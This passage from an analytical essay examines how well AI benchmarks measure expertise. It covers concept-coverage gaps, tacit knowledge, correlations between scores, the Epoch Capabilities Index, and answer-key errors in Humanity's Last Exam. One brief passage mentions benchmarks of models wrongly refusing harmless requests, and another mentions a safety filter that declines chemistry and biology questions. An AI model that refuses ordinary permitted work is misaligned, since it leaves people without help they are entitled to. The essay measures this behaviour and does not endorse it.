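O*NET's categories are broad, and people have to decide where each test belongs. Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues avoid both problems in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) by taking their categories from a language model's internal activity.

A model represents each piece of text it processes as a long list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that learns to rewrite this list as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. Ideally, each item becomes active only on text about one thing, such as legal argument or loops in computer code. Another model labels each item based on the text that activates it. Bohacek and colleagues call these labelled items concepts.

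Researchers run a benchmark's questions through the model and add up how strongly each concept responds, adjusting for question length. A concept's coverage is its total divided by the average total for all concepts. If a dictionary had four concepts with totals of 6, 2, 0 and 0, the average would be 2 and the coverage scores would be 3, 1, 0 and 0, meaning the last two concepts are missing from the benchmark.

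The same activations show where the model does badly. Its score on a concept is its average score on the questions, weighted by how strongly each one activates the concept. If a concept's activation is 0.3 on a question the model gets right and 0.1 on one it gets wrong, the score is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1), or 75%.

Bohacek and colleagues first demonstrated the method on two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, with ten benchmarks of factual recall, maths, reasoning and social bias. In Llama's dictionary, they found 314 concepts, about 1% of the total, that none of the ten benchmarks covered. One was "Regulatory classification and compliance requirements". Others concerned an assistant explaining its limitations or saying why it needs more information. AGIEval, a set of exam questions, lacked "Careful qualification and nuanced explanation of complex topics". These gaps affect how faithfully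 the benchmarks reflect expertise, since an unsure expert would be expected to qualify an answer or ask for more facts.

The results were stable when the researchers repeatedly dropped a fifth of the questions, and the findings were broadly similar with Gemma's dictionary. A 2026 version of *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* extends the method to five open models and more than a dozen benchmarks.

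The method can't detect a gap in the benchmark if the model has the same gap. For example, if a model has no internal concept for the signs experienced nurses use to recognize that a patient is about to deteriorate, the dictionary has no entry for those signs, and the method can't flag them as missing from the benchmark. Gaps may therefore be hardest to detect in the areas of expertise where the model is weakest.

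The labels need checking too. One of the ten best-covered concepts was labelled "English Premier League football discussions, especially about Manchester teams", which is surprising for a collection of mostly maths and reasoning tests. Another label referred to adjusting the contrast of images, although Llama 3.1 8B handles only text. That concept actually responded to image metadata and Photoshop scripts. Retraining the autoencoder can also produce a different dictionary. A concept may be active merely because a question mentions a subject. For example, a word problem about a lawyer's hourly fee could activate legal concepts without testing knowledge of law.

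### What experts can't put into words

All of these methods look for gaps among things that a person or a model can name. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that much knowledge is hard to name. In a passage quoted in *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge*, he started from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". He called this tacit knowledge, and it includes the hunches and informed guesses that guide scientists before they have anything to state formally.

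Polanyi's best-known example, from *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), is recognising a face. Most people can pick out a friend in a crowd but can't say how they do it. Polanyi noted that the police could still draw out some of this knowledge by letting witnesses match what they remembered, but couldn't have described, to pictures of noses, mouths and other features.

In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins followed scientists who were trying to build a new type of laser, and found none who succeeded from published articles alone. They needed contact with somebody who had already built one. His book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) describes three kinds of tacit knowledge. The first is knowledge that people could state but haven't, because it is secret or nobody thought to mention it. The second is bodily, such as how to balance on a bicycle. The third is social knowledge, which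 people acquire only by living in a community, such as what counts as rude. A model may pick up much of the first kind if enough experts have mentioned it in passing in their writing. Bodily skill is a matter for robotics. Collins regards social knowledge as the hardest for machines, because the rules keep changing and nobody has written them all down.

Written tests miss tacit knowledge for two reasons. First, an answer key or rubric can include only what its writer can put into words. If a senior lawyer senses that a letter will antagonise the other side but can't say why, graders will have no criterion for marking it down. Second, the question writer has already done part of the expert's job by selecting the relevant details. A medical exam question gives the patient's age, symptoms and history, whereas a doctor in a clinic has to notice which of many details matter.

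Despite these two problems, tests can measure tacit knowledge, as Polanyi's police example suggests. They can look at what people do without asking them to explain it. Chess players show their skill by winning, and experts can say which of two reports is better without giving reasons. Tacit knowledge is hardest to test when only an expert can judge the result but the test uses a written rubric instead.

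A recent experiment tried to infer experts' tacit knowledge from their behaviour. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) used real online maths lessons in which a child has just made a mistake, such as answering 99 when asked for 6 × 9 + 2. Other researchers had already interviewed four expert tutors about how they respond to mistakes and turned the answers into a three-step guide. Cho and colleagues gave 320 of these conversations, with replies from both novices and experts, to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and asked it to extract the experts' way of thinking. They then compared the model's guidance with the interview-based guide.

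In one study, GPT-4o wrote replies to new mistakes. Without guidance, it tended to give the answer away, for example by telling the child that 6 × 9 + 2 is 56. It did better with the experts' own guide, and better than that, by about a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, with the guidance extracted from the conversations. In the other study, 456 people with no experience of maths tutoring wrote the replies.

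| Guidance for the novices | Points below the experts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Experts' own three-step guide | 0.43 |
| Guidance extracted from conversations | −0.09 |

The negative figure means the novices scored slightly higher than the experts, but the difference is too small to be meaningful. Cho and colleagues take the results as support for Polanyi, because the experts' behaviour contained useful guidance that their explanations lacked.

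That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The ratings covered usefulness and caring, and the extracted guidance clearly beat the experts' guide only on caring. It told tutors to begin by acknowledging the child's effort and to end with encouragement. The experts had put this into words too, but their guide mentions encouraging and motivating the student only as two of the options under its second and third steps. The extracted guidance may just have made encouragement more prominent. GPT-4o also did the scoring in the main analysis, and it rated its own guided replies above the human experts' replies. The study shows that transcripts can supply guidance that interviews underplay, but not whether a model has the tacit knowledge to teach a whole lesson, in which a tutor must also notice when a child has stopped listening.

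### Does untested mean unable?

These gaps don't show that models are bad at the untested work. Tomlinson and colleagues studied 200,000 conversations that Americans had with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot between January and September 2024, and used a model to match them to O*NET activities. Copilot did best at communicating, teaching, explaining and writing, and worst at generating images and analysing data. Yet Hudson's mapping includes no benchmarks for training and teaching others, which is close to one of Copilot's strengths, and 87 for analysing data or information, one of its weaknesses.

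This comparison is limited because Tomlinson and colleagues judged success from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and from a model's estimate of whether Copilot had completed the task. People also tend to ask a chatbot for things they expect it to do well, and explaining compound interest to one curious adult is easier than training a new member of staff. Models have improved a lot since 2024, so the poor result for data analysis is out of date, but they are unlikely to have got worse at explaining.

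People also pay for AI in areas that benchmarks neglect. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) sorts AI systems around the world by the activities they help with, and estimates that interactive activities account for 48% of their market value and physical activities for 12%. However, much of the interactive share comes from passing on information, which is very different from settling a dispute.

A benchmark can also cover a skill or occupation without showing that a model can do the work. *The AI Skills Shift* (2026) describes a set of 263 tasks that covers all 35 skills on a separate O*NET list, which works out at seven or eight tasks per skill across three levels of difficulty. The list includes installation and equipment maintenance, but written questions about maintaining a boiler don't test whether a model can maintain one. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) reports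 scores between 0.77 and 0.93 for a range of occupations but tests only one to four of the six to 13 activities relevant to each, so a high score may reflect a small part of the job.

Employment is also a questionable guide to what benchmarks should contain. A test that matched the US workforce would devote many of its tasks to cooking, cleaning and driving, and very few to surgery or bridge design, where mistakes can kill people. Wang and colleagues also weight occupations by total wages, which gives management a larger share, but wages don't measure the harm a bad answer can do either. An employer choosing a model cares about the mix of tasks in one office, while a regulator may care most about rare, dangerous tasks, so they would find different gaps in the same benchmarks.

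The best reason not to worry about the concentration on computing is that coding skills may carry over to other work. An agent that can program can also build a spreadsheet, search thousands of contracts or schedule a hospital's shifts. Wang and colleagues don't test how far these skills carry over. They accept that software skills could speed up many kinds of work, but add that general coding tests don't capture the details of other fields. Coding probably helps a lot with searching contracts and much less with judging which clause the other side will reject.

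Their analysis of how agents performed offers a little more evidence. Agents did best at self-contained mental work and at producing output, and they struggled to find information and to coordinate with others. Their trouble coordinating fits the idea that models lag where tests are scarce, but their trouble finding information doesn't, because getting information is among the most heavily tested activities. Models' scores on different tests also tend to rise together, which would make narrow coverage less of a problem if the pattern extended to untested work. Existing scores can't show whether it does, because they cover only tested work.

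## Does narrow coverage matter if scores rise together?

Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. If performance on untested work rises with them, a few maths and coding benchmarks could stand in for many others. An employer could then pick the model with the best scores and expect it to be the best at drafting contracts too.

A model that ranks high on one benchmark usually ranks high on others. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means that two tests put the models in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for tests from the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for tests from different categories. A model's rank on a coding test is therefore almost as good a guide to its rank on a maths test as its rank on another maths test would be.

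### The general factor

Charles Spearman found this pattern in people in 1904. He observed that scores on very different mental tests were positively correlated and proposed a single "general intelligence", or g, to explain the correlation (Krakauer, 2026, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*).

A general factor is a single underlying dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across tests. Krakauer looks for one with principal component analysis, which rescales every test to the same average and spread, then finds the weighted sum of the tests that captures the most variation between models. If every pair of K tests has the same positive correlation r, the sum captures a share of (1 + (K − 1)r) / K of that variation. Five tests that all correlate at 0.875 give (1 + 4 × 0.875) / 5, or 90%. Five unrelated tests would give 20%.

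Krakauer found a share of 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks of knowledge, maths, coding and science. Studies with more models and tests tend to find a smaller share. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks, and Krakauer cites a study of 591 models that found 66%. In people, the share is typically 40% to 60%.

These figures don't show that a single ability causes the scores. Krakauer distinguishes g as a statistical summary from g as a real capacity that explains why the tests correlate. Tests can also correlate because each draws on many small abilities, some of which they share, as the psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916. A single capacity would probably carry over to an untested task, while many small abilities would help only if the task needed the same ones.

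### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models on a single scale of general capability. It combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. A plain average wouldn't work because few models take every test, and a model that had taken only easy ones would look too good. Epoch instead uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

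expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which controls how fast scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty (145.4), the coding test WeirdML and the puzzle test ARC-AGI.

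| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

ARC-AGI separates models near its own difficulty more sharply, while WeirdML is informative over a wider range.

Epoch estimates capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from benchmark scores. Models scored on several tests link those tests to one another. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) introduced the method, using least squares to fit 1,324 scores. The current version is Bayesian and produces a range of plausible values for each model. Epoch publishes the mean with a 90% credible interval. A model qualifies if at least four of its scores, after adjustment, lie between 0.1 and 0.9. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch sets it by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

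Epoch AI likens the index to an IQ test and says it is designed to capture "a broad, underlying capability useful across many tasks". It also warns that highly specialised models may get low scores and that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks. Ho and colleagues say that one number can't cleanly capture a model's capabilities, and that they used one for simplicity.

The simple version works well, though. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, it explained 71% of the variance on average. It also did well on a measure outside the index, the length of task a model can complete, which the research organisation METR estimates from how long the tasks take people. Capability estimates explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of that length, compared with a median of 62% for the individual benchmarks with enough data. This is good evidence that a composite can beat a single test,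 but only weak evidence about neglected kinds of work, because METR's tasks are mostly about software, which benchmarks already cover heavily.

A composite score also leaves out whatever its tests don't cover. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* notes that the general index includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch added 34 to build a separate cyber index. Epoch also calculates maths and software engineering indices from subsets of the general collection. A model with a maths index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well at maths as expected of a model with a general index of 160.

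### Why do the scores rise together?

Some of the correlation comes from comparing models of very different ability. Newer models are better than much older ones at nearly everything, and Epoch warns that this inflates its correlations, since some of its data stretch from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Similarly, shoe size correlates with vocabulary among children aged four to fourteen because both increase with age, but it is little help in predicting which of two ten-year-olds knows more words. An employer usually chooses between a few recent models, and correlations across six years of progress are a poor guide to how those models differ.

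Krakauer also found weaker correlations among newer models. The average correlation between scores on four benchmarks was 0.90 among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 0.73 among seven from the following six months, and 0.43 among four later models. The first component's share of the variance fell from 92% to 64%. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are far too few to establish a decline. Saturation may also have lowered the correlations, because scores near the maximum vary little.

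Developers' choices may explain much of the rest. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* contrasts two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one ability governs how well models do at seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on each one separately because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look about the same in both worlds.

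The general factor captured about half the variance in Epoch's data. The next component favours models that are good at operating computers but weaker at video and advanced maths. It was named "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models. The essay treats this as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on coding agents hadn't made its models exceptional at maths. However, the component was barely distinguishable from noise, and the maths gap may since have narrowed. In Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 have maths indices within a point of their general ones. Either skills that carry over or extra training in maths could explain any narrowing.

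Narrow benchmarks would be harder to defend in the contingent world. Developers would improve what they measure and what customers ask for, and scores on those things would rise together without being much evidence of progress elsewhere. They could be even weaker evidence about fields where answers are hard to check. In an analysis of recent acceleration, Epoch AI cautions that progress on such tasks may not have sped up as much as in maths and programming, which suit reinforcement learning because software can check the results. The fields that benchmarks neglect because they are hard to mark may therefore also be the ones where training helps least.

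As a direct test, the essay proposes finding an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual and checking whether scores on it follow the general factor. Outsiders can't easily run this test because they don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't tell what would be unusual for a model.

### Can scores tell knowledge from reasoning?

If one factor dominates, benchmarks with different names may provide much the same information. Desai and colleagues tested this by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capability and 39 of safety. They labelled each benchmark with a concept, such as knowledge, reasoning or refusal. They dropped four saturated benchmarks and four whose scores depended too heavily on the format of the answer. One of those four format-dependent benchmarks required one-word answers, even though 52 of its questions needed two words.

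They ranked the models on each of the remaining 48 benchmarks and correlated the rankings for every pair of benchmarks. This applies the logic of convergent and discriminant validity to whole groups of tests. Except for summarisation, capability tests with the same label agreed no more closely on average than those with different labels.

They also looked at individual questions on the 37 benchmarks with right-or-wrong answers. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted two statistical models, both of which use this formula for the chance of a correct answer:

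P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

Here θ is the AI model's ability and b is the question's difficulty. One version gives each AI model a single ability for both benchmarks, and the other gives it a separate ability for each benchmark. Desai and colleagues hid a fifth of the answers and compared how well the two versions predicted which were correct. They measured this with AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher predicted probability of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one.

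Modeling separate abilities raised the AUC by only 0.011 for pairs of one knowledge and one reasoning test, compared with 0.016 for pairs of reasoning tests. Separating knowledge from reasoning therefore helped no more than separating one reasoning test from another. The method can detect a difference when there is one, since the gain was 0.062 when tests of refusing harmful requests were paired with tests of wrongly refusing harmless ones.

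Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't remove the general factor. Knowledge and reasoning could be distinct abilities that both improve as models get better overall, just as shoe size and vocabulary both increase with age. They suggest subtracting what the first principal component predicts from each benchmark and examining what remains. The result held separately for models released before and after October 2024, so progress over time probably isn't the whole explanation, but the models also differ enormously in size.

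The test setup may have blurred the distinction further. Models had to answer multiple-choice questions with just a letter, within a limit of five tokens (pieces of words), so most of the reasoning tests gave them no room to write out their reasoning. The safest conclusion is that these tests, run this way, can't distinguish the two abilities, whether or not the abilities themselves differ.

Scoring format was a better predictor than the named concept of how closely two tests agreed. In a regression on tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, the coefficient was 0.275 for a shared format and 0.138 for a shared concept. When the formats were grouped into "model judge" and "everything else", the coefficients were 0.526 for format and −0.058 for concept. This larger gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because format and concept were nearly the same in this comparison. All the tests with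 a model judge were refusal tests, and all but one of the refusal tests had a model judge.

The bias benchmarks give cleaner evidence that a benchmark's design affects its scores. Correlations between racial and gender bias scores on the same benchmark were on average 0.72 higher than correlations between scores for the same kind of bias on different benchmarks. Similarly, scores on a legal benchmark and a medical one might correlate partly because the model judges for both give higher scores to confident, well-organised prose.

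The number of factors that researchers find also depends on the tests they put in. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), analysed 100 models' answers to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. Its method found two dimensions, general reasoning and safety, without using any information about what each benchmark was for. But Ai2 had chosen six reasoning benchmarks and ten safety benchmarks, and it points out that a different mix could reveal other abilities.

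### Equal scores, different answers

A composite score also hides which questions a model gets wrong. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) compared models' answers to the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro and 448 from GPQA. Models with similar accuracy gave different answers to 16% to 66% of the MMLU-Pro questions. Among models that got more than 60% right, the range was 16% to 38%.

If two models each get 70% of questions right and their mistakes are unrelated, exactly one of them will be right on 42% of the questions (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). The stronger models mostly disagreed less than that, so they probably share many mistakes, as one would expect if some questions are hard for all of them. They still disagreed often enough to be far from interchangeable.

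Yang and Wang use a simulation to show why this matters for research. In it, a researcher uses an AI annotator to find side effects in the notes of 10,000 patients, half of whom took a new drug. The drug's true effect is 1.0 in the units of the regression.

| Annotator's errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of side effects in treated patients, 1% in others | 93.6% | 0.37 |
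| Misses 3% of side effects in treated patients, 30% in others | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The two more accurate annotators distort the results more because their mistakes depend on whether the patient took the drug. One makes the drug look much safer than it is, and the other makes it look more dangerous.

They then reanalysed two published studies, replacing the human annotators with each of eight models in turn. The first was a trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 American first- and second-graders. Human graders' scores for the children's social studies essays had given an effect of 0.44. The scores from all eight models also showed a benefit, but it ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. Gemma-3-27B gave the estimate closest to the human graders', although its scores correlated less well with theirs (0.65) than the best-correlated model's did (0.73).

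The second study tested whether Russian state television credits officials with good economic news more often than it blames them for bad news. The original study, which used crowdsourced annotators, found that it does. Some models reproduced this result, but two of the eight produced the opposite one. One of those two was Gemma-3-27B, which had come closest to the human result on the essays.

That standard may itself be wrong, since crowdworkers also misread news reports. Yang and Wang didn't match the eight models on benchmark scores, and some of the models were fairly small, so some of the spread probably reflects differences in general ability. The reanalyses still show that a choice many researchers would treat as a technical detail can change a published conclusion.

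### The same ranking at different levels of competence

Even a perfect correlation wouldn't show that a model can do the untested work. Suppose five models take an employment law exam and then draft settlement letters, which lawyers mark on a rubric. A law firm considers 80% the minimum acceptable score on each task. The figures are invented.

| Model | Exam | Settlement letters |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 30% |
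| B | 92% | 26% |
| C | 90% | 22% |
| D | 88% | 18% |
| E | 85% | 14% |

Every model passes the exam comfortably, but none can write an acceptable letter. The correlations between the two tests don't show this gap. Both tests rank the models A, B, C, D, E, so the rank correlation is exactly 1. The ordinary correlation between the scores is 0.997, and with two tests the first principal component captures (1 + 0.997) / 2, or 99.8%, of the variance. By these measures, the letter scores add almost no information to the exam scores.

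The correlation misses this because it compares each score with the average for its own test. Subtracting 60 points from every model's letter score would leave the correlation unchanged. An index like Epoch's would record the low letter scores as a high difficulty for that test and rank the models as before. It could then predict quite accurately how a sixth model would do on the letters. But someone would have to mark some letters first, because the difficulty couldn't be estimated from the exam scores alone.

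High correlations between scores justify some reduction in testing. In Ai2's analysis, a tenth of the questions generally gave nearly the same ranking of models. A firm can reasonably use existing scores to decide which models to try first, and if a new kind of task ranks models as the old ones do, results from a few models will give a fair idea of how the others would perform. The ranking is less reliable for recent models with close scores, or for work unlike any of the tasks tested. It doesn't show whether even the best model is good enough, or whether two models with equal scores will make the same mistakes, so someone still has to read the letters the models write.

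## Do exam questions measure expert knowledge?

GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, two of the exams that developers cite most, consist of questions that specialists wrote to be hard for anyone outside their field. How strongly a high score on either indicates expert knowledge depends on who wrote the questions, how the organisers selected them, and whether the answer key is correct.

### Who counted as an expert

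GPQA (2023) counted people as experts if they held a PhD in the field or were studying for one. Experts wrote the multiple-choice questions, and others with the same background answered and criticised them. Skilled people from other fields then spent an average of more than half an hour on each question, with full access to the web. On the main set of 448 questions, the experts got about 65% right and the outsiders 34%, compared with 25% for guessing. Developers usually report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions on which the experts agreed with the answer key and most outsiders failed. Selecting questions this way makes the key more reliable, but it also removes those on which specialists disagree.

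Humanity's Last Exam is larger and much broader. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company, organised it, and Phan, Gatti and colleagues first described it in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025). The version published in Nature, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), reports that nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions contributed questions. Most were professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. They competed for $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author.

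Every question needed a short answer that experts would accept as unambiguous, and the organisers banned open-ended questions and matters of interpretation. One question asks how many paired tendons are supported by a small bone in a hummingbird's tail muscles. Another asks test-takers to use recent research on medieval pronunciation to identify the closed syllables in a verse of a Hebrew psalm.

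Several leading models tried each question before any human reviewer saw it. The organisers rejected a question if the models got it right or, for multiple-choice questions, if they did at least as well on average as random guessing. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this screening. Reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant fields then helped contributors improve their questions, and about 6,000 candidates remained after this stage. Organisers and expert reviewers chose the final 2,500 from these and kept a further set private to check whether models had merely learned the public questions.

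The human review was less thorough than this sequence suggests. Reviewers graded each question against a rubric. But according to Phan and colleagues, they didn't have to verify the full solution if that would take more than five minutes, which is very little time for a question that is supposed to need graduate training.

### What the filter does to the sample

The organisers kept only questions that models failed, so the exam is not a representative sample of what experts know. Suppose a field has 1,000 possible exam questions and a model can answer 900 of them. The model would score about 90% on an exam drawn at random from all 1,000, but zero on one drawn from the 100 it can't answer. The paper introducing the exam acknowledges this, describing the low early scores as "partially by design". It also cautions against reading much into small changes near zero, since models sometimes get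 a question right on one run and wrong on the next.

The filter also makes comparisons between models less fair. It removes the questions that a particular group of models could answer, so those models start with low scores. A later model scores somewhat higher just because it has different gaps, even if it knows no more overall. GPQA has less of this problem because its questions were filtered using people's answers.

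Mistakes in the answer key have a more serious effect. If a contributor submits a question with a wrong answer, a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong, and the question passes the filter. Suppose that 5% of 70,000 submitted questions had wrong answers, and that the models never gave the same wrong answers. All 3,500 would pass. If 13,000 questions passed in total, 27% of them would have wrong answers. The 5% is invented and some of the 70,000 attempts may have been repeats, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the exact figures. Rejecting most questions with correct answers and none with wrong answers greatly raises the error rate, and human reviewers then have to bring it back down.

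### From 3% to 53%

Scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose quickly. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* gives the scores up to GPT-5. The education company DeepLearning.AI reports the score for Claude Fable 5 in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (June 2026).

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% |
| o1 | 8.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% |

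The newest models have probably passed 53%. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second on HLE-Diamond, a version of the exam. The best GPT-4-based system originally scored 39% on GPQA. By September 2026, leading models scored so high on GPQA Diamond that Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped it from its index as saturated.

Some 2026 scores partly reflect company policy. Claude Fable 5 has safety filters that block many biology and chemistry questions and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The Decoder, a news site, reports that this happened on 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam. On GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with the older model's help and 55.56% when the tester, Vals AI, counted every refusal as a wrong answer. The lower score fairly measures how useful the product is to a chemist, but it badly understates what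 the model knows.

Neither score has a good human baseline. The results for Humanity's Last Exam list only models, and no single person could answer more than a small part of an exam that spans over a hundred subjects. A model that scores 53% therefore answers far more of the questions correctly than any one specialist could, though perhaps fewer of the hummingbird questions than an ornithologist would.

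### The FutureHouse audit

In July 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI agents for science, checked chemistry and biology questions from Humanity's Last Exam against published research. Ríos (2025) reports in *About accuracy in Humanity’s Last Exam* that the audit covered the 321 text-only questions and used both FutureHouse's literature-search agent and independent experts. The literature contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* puts the contradicted share more exactly at 29%, or about 93 questions. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of vetted questions called HLE Bio/Chem Gold.

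The organisers had already looked for errors in early 2025, when Scale AI offered rewards to people who found major mistakes in a beta version of the exam. After the audit, Phan and colleagues revised their paper and reported their own reviews, in which experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers across the exam and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. They also announced HLE-Rolling, a version they would keep updating.

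The 18% and 29% figures contradict each other less than they seem to, because they measure different things. FutureHouse's 29% is the share of answers that conflict with published evidence, while the exam team's 18% is the share that its reviewers disputed. Reviewers can wrongly dispute a correct answer, or accept a wrong one because the contributor's explanation sounds convincing. Published papers can be wrong too, and a question based on unpublished work, which the rules allowed, may have no paper to support it. Even the lower figure means that specialists rejected about one answer in six on an exam whose answers were supposed to be beyond dispute.

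In February 2026, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) published a larger revision, *HLE-Verified*, which reviewed all 2,500 questions. They work at the Chinese company Alibaba, whose Qwen models are also tested on the exam. Outside experts judged each question, answer and explanation. Several models also attempted each question eight times, to flag questions where their answers differed sharply from the answer key. Two independent teams then proposed repairs, and internal experts made the final decision. The team accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain.

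The number of correct answers may be higher than 668, because many of the revisions fixed notation or an explanation that doesn't affect scoring, and Zhai and colleagues classed a question as uncertain whenever they lacked the expertise to settle it. They limited their repairs to maths, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where they could check answers reliably, and treated the humanities much more cautiously. Using only the certified questions therefore gives an exam with fewer errors but an even heavier weighting towards science.

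One of the repaired questions concerns speculative decoding, a way of speeding up language models in which a draft model proposes each piece of text and a target model accepts or rejects it. The question asks what fraction of proposals the target accepts when the same model plays both roles. The original answer was "less than 1", because graphics chips round numbers slightly differently in the two roles. The revised answer is exactly 1. The acceptance rate is the smaller of 1 and the ratio of the two models' probabilities, and identical models give identical probabilities. The revised answer is right about the algorithm, but an engineer who has run this check on real hardware would have some grounds for defending the original, and the best response would probably explain both.

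### What a wrong key does to a high score

If a share w of the answers in a key are wrong, a model's score is

score = (1 − w) × a + w × m

where a is its accuracy on questions with a correct key and m is how often it gives the same wrong answer as the key on the others. A model that knows everything has a = 1 and m = 0, so it scores 1 − w. If 18% of the answers are wrong, it gets 82%.

For a low or middling score, errors in the answer key mainly make a model look worse than it is. If all of the 15.4% of answers that experts disputed were wrong, and Claude Fable 5 matched none of them, its 53% would correspond to 0.53 / 0.846, or about 63%, on the sound questions. Among high scores, the errors can make the better model score lower. Suppose that 18% of the key's answers are wrong, and that one model scores 82% and another 86%. The first model may have answered every question correctly, while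 the second must have given some of the key's wrong answers, perhaps because the exam was in its training data or because it repeats a mistake that is common among specialists.

A high score can also be evidence that the answer key is mostly correct. If a model gets 93% on GPQA Diamond, no more than 7% of the answers in the key can be wrong, unless the model reproduced some of the errors. There is no such reassurance yet for Humanity's Last Exam.

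Zhai and colleagues ran several models on the text-only questions before and after their corrections. The last two columns of the table cover only questions whose wording or answer they changed.

| Model | Whole exam, original | Whole exam, corrected | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% | 48% | 19% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% | 47% | 20% | 50% |
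| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 43% | 14% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 36% | 8% | 47% |

For most models, the gain on the whole exam is about 26% of the gain on the changed questions, which suggests that the changed questions make up roughly a quarter of the exam. The models did worse on these questions than on the rest before the corrections, and better afterwards. The filter would produce this pattern, because a question whose listed answer was wrong could pass it without being hard. But Zhai and colleagues also used models to find and repair errors, so some of their new answers may be biased towards the answers models tend to give.

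The corrections broke a tie but otherwise left the order of the seven models in the results unchanged. A buyer could have used the faulty exam to find the best model, but anyone using it to measure how far models are from expert knowledge would have been off by about 8 to 12 percentage points.

The errors also distorted the evidence on whether models know when they are unsure. The exam asks models to state their confidence, and the paper that introduced it reported that they often gave wrong answers with high confidence. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error, which measures the gap between its confidence and its accuracy, fell from 63 to 28 after the corrections. The model had seemed overconfident partly because the original answer key marked some of its confident, correct answers as wrong.

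### Questions from regulators and professional bodies

Both exams cover academic subjects, so they test little of what an electrician or a flight attendant needs to know. In *ORQA*, Krishnan, Chang and Nagaraj (2026) tried to fill this gap without hiring experts in every occupation. Their benchmark, published in September 2026, has 480 questions on 116 occupations, with at least one occupation from each of the 21 major groups they drew on in the US occupational classification.

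The researchers drew up a list of trusted publishers for each occupation, such as regulators, licensing bodies and professional associations. The list for registered nurses, for example, included the American Nurses Association, state nursing boards and federal health agencies. Software searched only these publishers' sites, and GPT-4o picked out passages of one to three sentences that contained professional knowledge. The software turned each passage into a question with six options, always including "all of the above" and "none of the above". The passage had to establish the correct answer by itself.

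One question for veterinarians is about limiting exposure to anaesthetic gases during surgery on large animals. Guidance from OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, sets the limit at 2 parts per million over one hour. Claude Opus 4.6 got this right, while GPT-5.4 chose 1 part per million over two hours.

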